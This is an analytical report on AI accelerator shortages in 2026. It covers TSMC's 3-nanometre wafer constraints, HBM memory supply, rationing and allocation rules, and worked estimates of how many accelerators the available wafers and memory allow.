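# AI accelerator shortages: what limits supply and how to tell what buyers really want

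## What an AI accelerator is made of and what rationing means

An AI accelerator is a processor package designed to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do similar work. Each one needs a logic chip from the most advanced manufacturing lines, several stacks of fast memory, and a packaging step that joins the two. Very few firms supply each of these inputs, and since 2023 they have been unable to meet demand.

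The shortage continued in late 2026. In October, C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, said that the gap between supply and demand remained large, that customers kept raising their requests, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

Analysts can normally estimate what buyers want from what they buy. During a shortage, though, sales show only how much the seller had. Orders may overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

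### From design file to data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel outlined the supply chain in the opening question of *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive. In his account, Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, which makes the logic chips and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A manufacturer in Taiwan then assembles the racks.

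The logic chip, or die, does the arithmetic. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, makes many identical dies on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cuts them apart. Accelerators need a leading-edge node, one of the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume use. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, the main accelerators of 2025 were made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes, and TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced-node production. Phone chips and ordinary server processors (CPUs) compete for the same production lines. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described working with customers to divide wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, so a form of rationing begins before the accelerators are made.

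High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. It is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the common type of working memory. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks in one unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

These steps happen at different times. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. Packaging can't start without the HBM, so the designer must obtain it at least 8 weeks before shipping. For an accelerator that ships on 31 December, the logic die is made around 10 September and packaged in early November. These dates use central values, and Epoch AI treats each lag as a range.

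Because of these lags, Epoch AI matches accelerators shipped in calendar 2025 with wafers from about September 2024 through August 2025. Comparing 2025 shipments with 2025 wafers would use the wrong wafers for a third of the year, which is a significant error in a fast-growing industry.

After shipment, the accelerator goes into a server. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study of how AI spending enters the national accounts, lists the main firms at this stage. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, while Quanta, Wiwynn and Foxconn build them for other brands. The servers then go to data centre operators. The largest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, together hold about 65% of the world cloud market. AI developers come last. Some, including Google, run their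 own data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic own few large ones and mostly rent computing from cloud companies.

Making one more accelerator in existing factories takes sixteen weeks. Adding factories takes far longer, though Wei and Huang give different figures. Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a technology and product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. Huang told Patel that adding chip capacity is a two- to three-year problem. The figures probably differ because Wei included developing the process, while Huang seems to have meant adding capacity for a process that already works. In the meantime, TSMC can get some extra output by converting older equipment and running its plants harder, but on either figure, an analyst looking a few quarters ahead should treat supply as close to fixed.

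The shortages extend beyond chips. In June 2026, Wei said that "restrictions are everywhere", naming testing, cooling and electric power as well as logic, memory and packaging (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC was also short of manufacturing equipment, and the equipment makers blamed their own suppliers.

### Demand, orders and purchases

Several words that are nearly interchangeable in a normal market come apart in a shortage.

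- True demand is the quantity a buyer would take at a stated price if it could have as much as it wished. The price is part of the definition: a company that would take 50 accelerators at $30,000 each might take only 35 at $42,000.
- An order is a request that a buyer has formally placed with a seller.
- A purchase is what the buyer receives and pays for.
- Backlog is the total of orders that a seller has accepted and not yet delivered.
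- Rationing means that a seller supplies less than buyers want at the going price and divides it by some rule other than price. That rule is the allocation rule.

A backlog on its own is weak evidence of rationing. Suppose a firm ships 1,000 accelerators a week, starts each one only when an order arrives, and takes 16 weeks to make it. The firm will have a backlog of 16,000 units even if it has spare factory capacity and turns nobody away. A backlog suggests a shortage when it grows faster than production time can explain, and even then only if buyers really want what they have ordered.

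Suppose three buyers, A, B and C, want 50, 30 and 20 accelerators at the going price, and the seller has 60. True demand is 100, but the seller will sell 60 however it allocates them, so sales understate demand by 40. The allocation rule determines how many each buyer gets. This example assumes that all three order exactly what they want.

| Allocation rule | A (wants 50) | B (wants 30) | C (wants 20) | A's share of sales |
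|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to orders | 30 | 18 | 12 | 50% |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| First come, first served: A, then B, then C | 50 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| First come, first served: C, then B, then A | 10 | 30 | 20 | 17% |

An outsider who sees only the sales cannot tell how much the buyers wanted. If the sales were 30, 18 and 12, the buyers may have wanted 100 in total and received three-fifths of it. They may have wanted exactly 30, 18 and 12, in which case there was no shortage. Or they may have wanted 500, 300 and 200 and received 6% of the total.

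The division of sales among buyers is no better a guide to what each one wants. Under equal shares, each buyer would also get 20 if A had wanted 20 and C had wanted 50. When A is first in the queue, C has no recorded sales, and a careless reader would conclude that C wanted none. A accounts for half of true demand, but its share of sales ranges from 17% to 83% even though no buyer's demand changes.

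Sales show the minimum level of demand. If no buyer accepts units it does not want, each buyer wanted at least what it received, so total demand was at least 60. Estimating actual demand requires more information, such as the allocation rule, the orders, or the prices at which buyers resell or rent out their units.

Sellers know more than outsiders do, but they rarely publish it. On TSMC's July call an analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and more advanced chips was 30% to 50% above what the company could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number and answered that the gap was "very big". (In the example demand exceeds supply by 67%.)

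### Each tier has its own demand

The example so far has one seller and one layer of buyers. The real chain has several layers, and the quantity wanted differs from layer to layer, even when everyone is honest.

A cloud company's order for accelerators can differ widely from its customer's need, because the customer wants to use accelerators that are already installed, while the order adds to the company's stock. If an AI developer needs 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours, it needs 10,000 accelerators running continuously. A cloud company with 8,000 suitable accelerators free needs 2,000 more from Nvidia to serve that developer. It may order 6,000 if it expects other tenants next year, or none if its new building has no power yet.

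This difference makes orders swing more than use does. Imagine a cloud company with 10,000 accelerators in service, all of them busy, that replaces 1,000 a year. If its customers' needs grow by 10%, it must order 2,000 that year, twice as many as usual. If use then stopped growing, its orders would fall back to 1,000. A doubling of orders to Nvidia is therefore poor evidence that AI developers need twice as much computing.

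At the next tier up, Nvidia's demand for wafers depends on its inventory, the timing of its next product and how many dies fail testing. Google and Amazon span several tiers because they design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Much of their demand reaches the foundry and the memory makers without appearing as an order for finished accelerators from an outside seller.

To plan its factories, TSMC asks its direct customers, the chip designers, what they will need. It also asks what Wei calls the customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies. Wei said he believed each of them was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth," because chief executives are aggressive by profession. Sincere forecasts can also overstate total demand. If two cloud companies each plan to win the same AI developer as a tenant, their combined forecasts count that developer twice.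 TSMC therefore makes its own judgement and checks the progress of data centres, down to buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage.

### Why the price does not rise until the queue is gone

An economist would first ask why a seller with a queue this long does not charge more. In the example, suppose the three buyers would want 35, 15 and 10 units if the price were $42,000 instead of $30,000. Demand would then match the supply of 60 units, and the seller would collect an extra $720,000. By rationing at $30,000 instead, the seller leaves that money with the buyers.

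Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, which he called "a bad business practice", and that it keeps to a price once it has quoted it. He said Nvidia works out forecasts with its customers and then fills purchase orders in the order they arrive, though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre is not ready. He rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia deliberately steers chips to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to keep them in business. Huang is describing his own company, and the exception for readiness leaves Nvidia a good deal of room for judgement. His account is therefore better evidence that Nvidia does not auction its chips than that it strictly follows the queue.

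The commercial reason for restraint is to keep buyers coming back. Fortune (2024), covering Nvidia's February results, observed that Huang needed customers to trust that he was not playing favourites, since otherwise they might order more than they needed or turn to AMD, a rival designer. By September the pressure had grown. Fortune (2024) reported that customers saw each chip they received as an advantage over competitors who went without, and that Huang had to divide the supply without endangering customer relationships. An auction would settle who gets the chips this quarter, but it would risk pushing the losing bidders towards other suppliers for years.

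TSMC's position is similar, though press accounts of it differ. The company was openly short of supply when Wei spoke at its shareholder meeting on 4 June 2026. He told investors that he would keep prices stable, according to the headline of Morales (2026), *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*. *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes a narrower commitment. Asked whether TSMC could raise prices, Wei said he would "like to do that" and ruled out only abrupt increases like those some memory firms had imposed. Daily Sabah quoted him calling such sudden increases "not sustainable". The narrower version fits his words better, so a model of the industry should let wafer prices rise gradually rather than hold them constant.

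Six weeks later Wei gave his reasons. He said customers could not survive a price four or five times higher, and TSMC did not want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC also valued being a company they could trust. With Nvidia, that trust partly takes the place of a contract. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract after nearly thirty years of business.

Elsewhere in the supply chain, formal commitments keep prices fixed. Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments for foundry work, memory and packaging at almost $100 billion. Cloud companies sell much of their computing through negotiated agreements that commit the customer to a minimum annual spend, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain. If such an agreement also fixes the price, a surge in demand can't change it until renewal. Cloud companies also rent accelerators by the hour at published prices. These can change immediately,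 so they are a better guide to the state of the market, but they cover only the customers who rent that way.

Not all suppliers hold back on price during a shortage, and memory makers show the least restraint. Wei told investors in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, which means that direct production costs took only 14% of its revenue. TSMC's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 67.7%, and the company attributed that quarter's rise mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. Margins differ for many reasons, but this gap is consistent with what Wei said about pricing. The same shortage can therefore show up mostly in prices at one tier of the supply chain and in queues at the next, so an analyst who tracks only prices or only queues will misjudge its size.

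## Counting the accelerators that foundry capacity allows

To estimate the coming supply of accelerators, an analyst can start with logic wafers, since every accelerator needs at least one large die cut from them. This gives an upper limit, because it assumes there is enough memory and packaging capacity to use all the logic dies.

### From wafers to accelerators

The calculation has four terms:

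accelerators = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package

Wafer starts are the blank wafers that enter the production line in a given period. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. Dies per package is the number of large logic dies in one accelerator.

The number of dies per wafer depends on geometry. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 dies of 800 mm² if none were wasted. But the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so a good many positions at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts them:

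dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. With d = 300 mm and A = 800 mm², the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. An 800 mm² die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so designers who want a bigger processor join two dies in one package.

Yield is harder to estimate, because foundries and their customers rarely publish it. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random with a density of D per square centimetre, and the share of dies with no defect is e^(−AD), where A is the die area, now in square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per cm², only 45% of 8 cm² dies have no defect. Designers recover many of the damaged dies by switching off the faulty part, so the saleable yield is higher than the formula gives. A reasonable round assumption for saleable yield is 70%.

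With that yield, 10,000 wafers give 10,000 × 64 × 0.7 ÷ 2 = 224,000 two-die accelerators.

| Assumed yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die accelerators per wafer | Accelerators from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 16.0 | 160,000 |
| 70% | 45 | 22.4 | 224,000 |
| 90% | 58 | 28.8 | 288,000 |

The highest estimate is 1.8 times the lowest, although all three use the same wafers. The package design matters as much as the yield, because an accelerator with four such dies would halve every figure in the last two columns. Readers therefore can't check an estimate unless it states both assumptions.

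### Why 3-nanometre wafers ran short

Wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3, mattered most in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how this happened. Chiam, Xie and Wang write for SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that sells its supply models to subscribers, and their figures are the firm's estimates.

N3 began to earn revenue in 2023, and for its first few years it mainly served phones and personal computers. Its main customers were Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, while most AI accelerators were still on older processes. Accelerator designers then moved to N3 at almost the same time. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses N3, while its predecessor, Blackwell, uses the 4NP process. Google moved to N3 with its TPU v7, Amazon with Trainium3, and Meta with its own smaller programme. AMD had already adopted N3 and is keeping it for part of its next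 product. The processors and network switches used alongside the accelerators moved to N3 as well.

In the SemiAnalysis model, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. "AI" here includes host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. If N3 output stayed flat, AI would get about 43% more wafers in 2027, and everyone else would get about a third of their 2026 wafers. TSMC is adding capacity, so other customers should lose less than that. Some of them are also leaving by choice, since phone makers had planned to move their best chips to N2, the next process.

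A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm² each, and at 0.1 defects per cm² about 580 of those would be free of defects. The same wafer gives 22 two-die accelerators, so on these assumptions each accelerator displaces about 26 phone processors.

TSMC doesn't report how many N3 wafers go to AI, but its revenue offers a partial check. N3 brought in 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when total revenue was $40.2 billion. In the third quarter, the share was 33% and the total was $46.7 billion. If wafers make up a steady part of total revenue, N3 revenue rose by about 28% in three months. Revenue from the 5-nanometre family fell by about 1%, which fits TSMC's statement that it was converting 5-nanometre tools to N3. A higher price per wafer would also raise N3 revenue, so the 28% doesn't measure growth in wafer output.

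An N3 count also leaves out a large part of 2026 production. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin that year, and Blackwell's 4NP process belongs to the 5-nanometre family. Each 5-nanometre tool that TSMC converts to N3 may therefore increase Rubin output but reduce Blackwell output. A full count needs a separate line for each process.

### Testing a published conversion

Chiam and colleagues thought that some N3 wafers might move from phones to AI. They saw signs that phone makers, who had ordered for slight growth, would have to plan for a double-digit fall because memory prices were pushing up the cost of handsets. They put smartphone wafer starts on N3 at 437,000 for 2026 and estimated that moving 5% of them to AI would allow about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or about 0.3 million more TPU v7s.

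The Rubin figure looks low. Five per cent of 437,000 is 21,850 wafers. If a Rubin has two dies of about 800 mm² and the yield is 70%, those wafers are enough for about 490,000 GPUs, nearly five times the published number.

Rounding accounts for some of the gap. The article also gives a larger case, in which moving 25% of the phone wafers lets TSMC make about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. A fifth of 0.7 million is 0.14 million, which rounds to 0.1 million, so the larger case is the better one to test. It implies 6.4 Rubins per wafer, while the die arithmetic gives 22.4, about three and a half times as many.

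Yield could explain the rest only if it were very poor. A wafer with 64 dies would make 32 Rubins if every die worked, so 6.4 Rubins per wafer means a yield of 20%. That would require about 0.2 defects per cm² and no recovery of damaged dies. A yield that low isn't impossible for a new product, but N3 had been in production for about three years.

Another possibility is that SemiAnalysis counted the other N3 chips that each Rubin needs, along with the GPU itself. The article lists several in Nvidia's systems: the Vera CPU, the switches that connect the GPUs, and the signal processors in the optical links. At a 70% yield, 6.4 Rubins per wafer leaves room for seven large dies per GPU, five of them outside the GPU itself. That seems like a lot, given that several GPUs share each switch. But if the yield were 45%, the other chips would only have to equal two and a half large dies per GPU to give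 the same 6.4.

The 16-week lag between die and shipment might also matter. If SemiAnalysis counted only accelerators that could ship in 2026, and only wafers that TSMC could still redirect after the article appeared in March, about half of the year's wafers would qualify. The 5% case would then give about 240,000 Rubins, still well above 140,000. This reading may be wrong, because the article refers to enabling production and sets no shipping deadline. The published figure may also contain a mistake.

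The free part of the article gives neither a die size nor a yield, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right. The difference greatly changes any estimate of Rubin supply based on the model. AI takes nearly 60% of N3 output in 2026, which leaves at most about 40% for phones. If the phones' 437,000 wafers are 40% or less of the total, then total N3 output is at least 1.1 million wafers and AI receives at least 650,000. Those 650,000 wafers would be enough for 4.2 million Rubins at 6.4 per wafer, or 14.6 million at 22.4 per wafer.

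The higher figure overstates the number of working systems, because the AI share includes wafers for CPUs and switches. An analyst who starts with all AI wafers should divide by the silicon in a whole system, including its share of those other chips. Dividing by the two GPU dies alone is right only if the wafers carry nothing else. For now, it makes sense to report a range for Rubin and state the assumption behind each end.

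### Why TSMC cannot add wafers quickly

Chips are made in cleanrooms, halls with filtered air and very stable floors, which must be built before a new production line can be installed. In March, Chiam and colleagues identified cleanroom space as the reason TSMC could not start more N3 wafers, and they expected the company to fall short of demand for the next two years. They also traced the shortage to earlier caution. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

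Wei told investors in April that TSMC would build another N3 fab, or chip factory, in Tainan, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, which put the time needed to build a fab at two to three years. By October he had added one more in the same city, as 张, in *台积电法说会*, reported from the third-quarter call. The schedule for N3 then looked like this:

| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
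|---|---|
| Tainan, announced by April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

张 described the Arizona date as earlier than planned. But in April, Wei had promised the second half of 2027, which includes the third quarter, so TSMC may have gained anything from a few weeks to several months. Dies finished in Arizona in September 2027 would reach customers as accelerators around the start of 2028. New fabs also start with low output and take time to fill.

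In October 2026 the building in Arizona was complete and TSMC was installing the equipment, but volume production was still at least nine months away. If tools arrive late, part of a finished building will stand empty.

Tool supply became the main public complaint in December. On the 4th, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in front of President Trump and the heads of several of its largest customers. Wei told the customers that he had no more wafers to give them. He said the equipment makers "did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*). He then pointed out executives from three of them and suggested that customers ask them instead (三立新聞網, *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」*). The three companies were ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns, and Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose machines deposit and etch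 the layers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied from the same stage that she could not leave without asking for more wafers (凤凰网, 2026, *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基*).

Wei was joking, and a supplier under pressure has an interest in blaming someone else. His complaint also seems to conflict with what TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in July, which was that the company worked with toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Deliveries may have slipped in the five months between the two statements. Huang may also have been referring to the plan TSMC had already set, and Wei to the much larger amount that customers wanted.

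TSMC's forecasts of its own needs make the complaint more believable. At a trade show in September, Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice-president, said that the company's estimate of the equipment it would buy for 2026 had risen from a baseline of 1.0 at the end of 2025 to 1.5 in the first quarter and 1.9 by July. These numbers come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a newsletter item that relays a Taiwanese report, so they deserve less weight than a company transcript. If they are right, toolmakers learned within about seven months that TSMC wanted nearly twice as much equipment as they had planned for.

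Toolmakers were already blaming their own suppliers in June. On the July call, an analyst noted that ASML had just announced more capacity for its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, but that it would not arrive until 2028.

### Reading TSMC's spending

Capital spending is the most visible sign of future capacity, but rising tool prices make it easy to misread. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, or about 15% at the midpoint. It assigned 70% to 80% of the money to advanced processes. Wei attributed the increase mainly to rising demand and secondarily to higher tool prices. If tool prices had risen by 5%, for example, the larger budget would have bought only about 9% more equipment.

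In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Its actual capital spending had fallen from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. A shortage of tools would produce this pattern, since a company can't pay for machines that haven't arrived. But ordinary variation in the timing of bills would too, so one quarter's spending is weak evidence either way.

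Announcements about Arizona need even more care. TSMC said in July that it would invest another $100 billion there, bringing the total to $265 billion, but it gave no timetable and said the pace would depend on the market. At the December ceremony Wei mentioned $100 billion again, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then clarified that Wei's $100 billion was the July commitment and the total was still $265 billion, 凤凰网 reported. The new fab will not add N3 wafers in any case. Trump said it would make 1.4-nanometre chips, which TSMC does not plan to produce in volume until 2028.

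The number of factories is also a poor substitute for the number of wafers. Wei's October figures were 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, but the 13 include packaging plants as well as logic fabs for several processes. Only N3 fabs with a production date belong in an N3 forecast.

### Where extra wafers could come from

Until the new fabs open, most of the added output has to come from existing lines. Besides converting 5-nanometre tools, TSMC is shifting work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Chiam and colleagues expected effective use of N3 to exceed 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was sending some process steps to other fabs. An analyst who treats rated capacity as a hard limit will therefore slightly underestimate output. These methods can add only a limited amount, though, because the borrowed tools are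 also needed for other production.

TSMC began making N2 in high volume in late 2025 and expects annual output to double in 2027, 郑 reported. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% between the second and third quarters of 2026. At first, N2 will probably help accelerator supply mostly indirectly, as phone makers move to it and free up N3 wafers. Designers can't simply transfer a finished N3 accelerator to N2, because a chip's layout is specific to its process. N2 also needs its own cleanrooms and tools, so TSMC has to choose how much of each new building and tool delivery to give it.

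Samsung and Intel are the other companies with comparable processes. Samsung has won work on two Tesla chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues. Intel has US government support. Wei argued in July that changing foundries takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the technology, test chips on it and wait for capacity. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but a design made for one foundry does need substantial rework for another, so new contracts won't produce many accelerators in the next year or two.

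Small size also limits how much TSMC's rivals can add. If TSMC has 90% of advanced production and its rivals share the other 10%, a 50% increase in the rivals' output would give the world only 5% more advanced wafers. That is far less than the 30% to 50% shortfall that the analyst on the July call assumed.

TSMC has also looked for capacity outside its own plants. In October Wei said TSMC was in talks with TeraFab, a chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, about using some of its output, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. TeraFab was still being planned and would need the same scarce tools.

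## Counting the accelerators that memory supply allows

The wafer count assumed enough memory for every logic die. To drop that assumption, an analyst can divide the HBM that makers can supply by the amount in each accelerator. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They also make more than 90% of all DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

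### How makers build and test a stack

HBM starts out as DRAM wafers. The maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with metal to carry signals up and down the stack. It grinds the wafers from the back until they are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cuts out the dies, and bonds eight or twelve of them into a stack. The stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. Micron makes its base dies in-house, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Samsung makes its latest ones on its foundry's 4-nanometre process, according to 권's report on the company's October call, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026).

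Each added layer is another chance to spoil the stack. Makers test the dies first, but thinning and bonding can still damage them. If each layer survives with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each layer survives | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

These survival rates are only illustrations, since makers don't publish theirs. A failed stack also wastes the good dies inside it.

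Requiring higher speeds lowers the yield further, because one slow layer can disqualify the whole stack. A stack of HBM4, the generation that took over during 2026, has 2,048 data connections and moves about 2.8 terabytes per second when each connection runs at 11 gigabits (Gb) per second. Nvidia was asking for roughly that speed, and Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that memory makers were struggling to reach it at acceptable yields. They thought Micron was behind the other two makers.

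Micron's own account is more favorable. The company told investors in December 2025 that its HBM4 ran at over 11 Gb per second. By June, according to S&P Global (2026), a Micron executive was reporting that shipments for Nvidia's Rubin systems had begun in March and that yields were improving faster than expected. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, since a company can ship fast stacks while scrapping many slow ones. SK hynix said in October that its HBM4 yield had beaten its plan and that it had raised the target, but did not give the number.

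Before buying HBM in volume, each accelerator designer tests each maker's stacks with its own processor, a step called qualification. Designers do this because packaging joins the HBM permanently to the processor, so one bad stack in a Rubin can ruin two good logic dies and seven good stacks. HBM that has qualified with Nvidia must still qualify separately with AMD and Google, and every new generation has to qualify again. In early October, a Hungarian hardware site ran a headline that Samsung's HBM4E, the next generation, had passed Nvidia's qualification (listed among related news in HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026)). If the headline is right, HBM4E passed months before mass production, which Samsung plans to start in the first half of 2027.

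An analyst should count HBM separately for each customer, because even a maker with 30% of world output adds nothing to the supply of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators until Nvidia has approved its stacks. Last year's market shares are also a poor guide, because a maker's share can change quickly after approval. Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue.

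### HBM's share of DRAM wafers

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers and gives far fewer bits from each one. In December 2025 Micron described a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", the standard memory in PCs and servers, meaning that the wafers needed for one bit of HBM could produce three bits of DDR5. HBM gives fewer bits because its vertical connections and extra circuits take up room on each die, and more of the output fails. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to go higher with HBM4E. Part of the reason is that the dies for HBM4E and its successor are larger and need more steps of metal wiring, as Samsung said in October.

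SemiAnalysis published enough figures to work out how much of the industry HBM takes up. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 27.7 billion Gb of DRAM in 2026. They put this at 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. Dividing gives both totals:

all DRAM ≈ 27.7 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 396 billion Gb

HBM ≈ 27.7 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 34.6 billion Gb

HBM is therefore about 9% of the bits. If it needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, its share of the wafers is 3 × 8.75 ÷ (3 × 8.75 + 91.25), or about 22%. If it needs four times as many, its share is about 28%.

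There are 8 gigabits in a gigabyte, so 34.6 billion Gb is 4.3 billion GB. A Rubin carries 288 GB in eight stacks of 36 GB, so the year's HBM would be enough for about 15 million Rubin-sized packages before any losses in packaging. That number depends heavily on how much memory each package carries.

| Memory per accelerator | Accelerators filled by 34.6 billion Gb |
|---|---|
| 192 GB, as in the first Blackwells | 22.5 million |
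| 288 GB, as in Rubin | 15.0 million |
| 1,152 GB, four times Rubin | 3.8 million |

The last row is plausible. Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's successor to Rubin, to carry about four times as much HBM, and they expected Google and Amazon to move from eight-layer to twelve-layer stacks. When each accelerator uses more memory, HBM output can grow quickly while the number of accelerators it supports stays flat or falls.

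The 15 million figure is based on a quantity that SemiAnalysis called "demand." If that means what buyers wanted, and makers could not supply it all, the true limit was lower.

A rough check against wafer production gives some support to the figure of 15 million Rubins. CSIS relayed a report that OpenAI had secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 40% of world output. That implies world output of 27 million wafers a year, and HBM's 22% share would be about 6 million. Fifteen million Rubins from 6 million wafers is 2.5 per wafer. The second method starts from the die. If an HBM die holds 3 GB and measures 120 mm², the formula used earlier for logic dies gives 528 dies per wafer. If 60% of the dies and 75% of the finished stacks work, a wafer yields about 20 stacks, again enough for 2.5 Rubins. With yields of 70% and 85%, it would be enough for 3.3. The die size and yields are assumptions,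 but the results of the two methods are much closer to each other than the published and calculated figures for Rubins per N3 wafer were.

### Why freed memory goes less far than it seems

A 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free 27.7 billion Gb of ordinary DRAM. This equals "nearly 80%" of HBM demand, but the same wafers would yield much less HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit, they would yield 9.2 billion Gb, enough for 4 million Rubins, or 3 million if it takes four times as much. Makers would also need more equipment for thinning and stacking. In SemiAnalysis's milder case, a 10% fall in shipments, the gain would be about 1.6 million Rubins at most.

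Accelerator designers can also stretch the memory supply by using shorter stacks. From 1,200 good dies, a maker can build 100 twelve-layer stacks or 150 eight-layer ones. The shorter stacks would go into 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory. On its October call, SK hynix confirmed that some customers were moving to shorter stacks and described this as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. SK hynix did not name Nvidia, though press reports did. The company added that larger dies would make up for much of the lost memory. If the die grows from 3 GB to 4 GB with HBM4E, for example, an eight-layer stack holds 32 GB, only 4 GB less than a twelve-layer stack of HBM4.

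Accelerators also require ordinary DRAM for their host processors. Chiam and colleagues noted that Nvidia's Vera processor has 1,536 GB, three times as much as its predecessor. A full Rubin rack has 36 Vera processors and 72 GPUs, so each GPU comes with 768 GB of ordinary DRAM as well as its 288 GB of HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, that HBM uses as much capacity as 864 GB of ordinary DRAM. Counting only the HBM therefore misses almost half of the DRAM wafer capacity that a Rubin system uses.

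### When ordinary DRAM became as profitable as HBM

Until 2026, HBM had higher margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave makers a reason to move wafers to it. But they sell HBM mostly under contracts that fix the price about a year ahead, so ordinary DRAM prices rise sooner in a shortage. By March, Chiam and colleagues wrote, margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or even above those on contracted HBM. A customer who wanted extra HBM would probably have to pay more than the contract price.

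In September 2026 a DDR5 chip holding 16 gigabits cost $48, up from $8.70 the previous October, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). That is a rise from $4.35 to $24 per GB. If HBM uses three times as much wafer area per GB as DDR5, it has to sell for three times as much per GB to bring in the same revenue from a wafer. The break-even price of a 36 GB HBM stack therefore rose from about $470 to about $2,600, before the added cost of stacking. The DDR5 prices come from an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, and the largest buyers may pay less.

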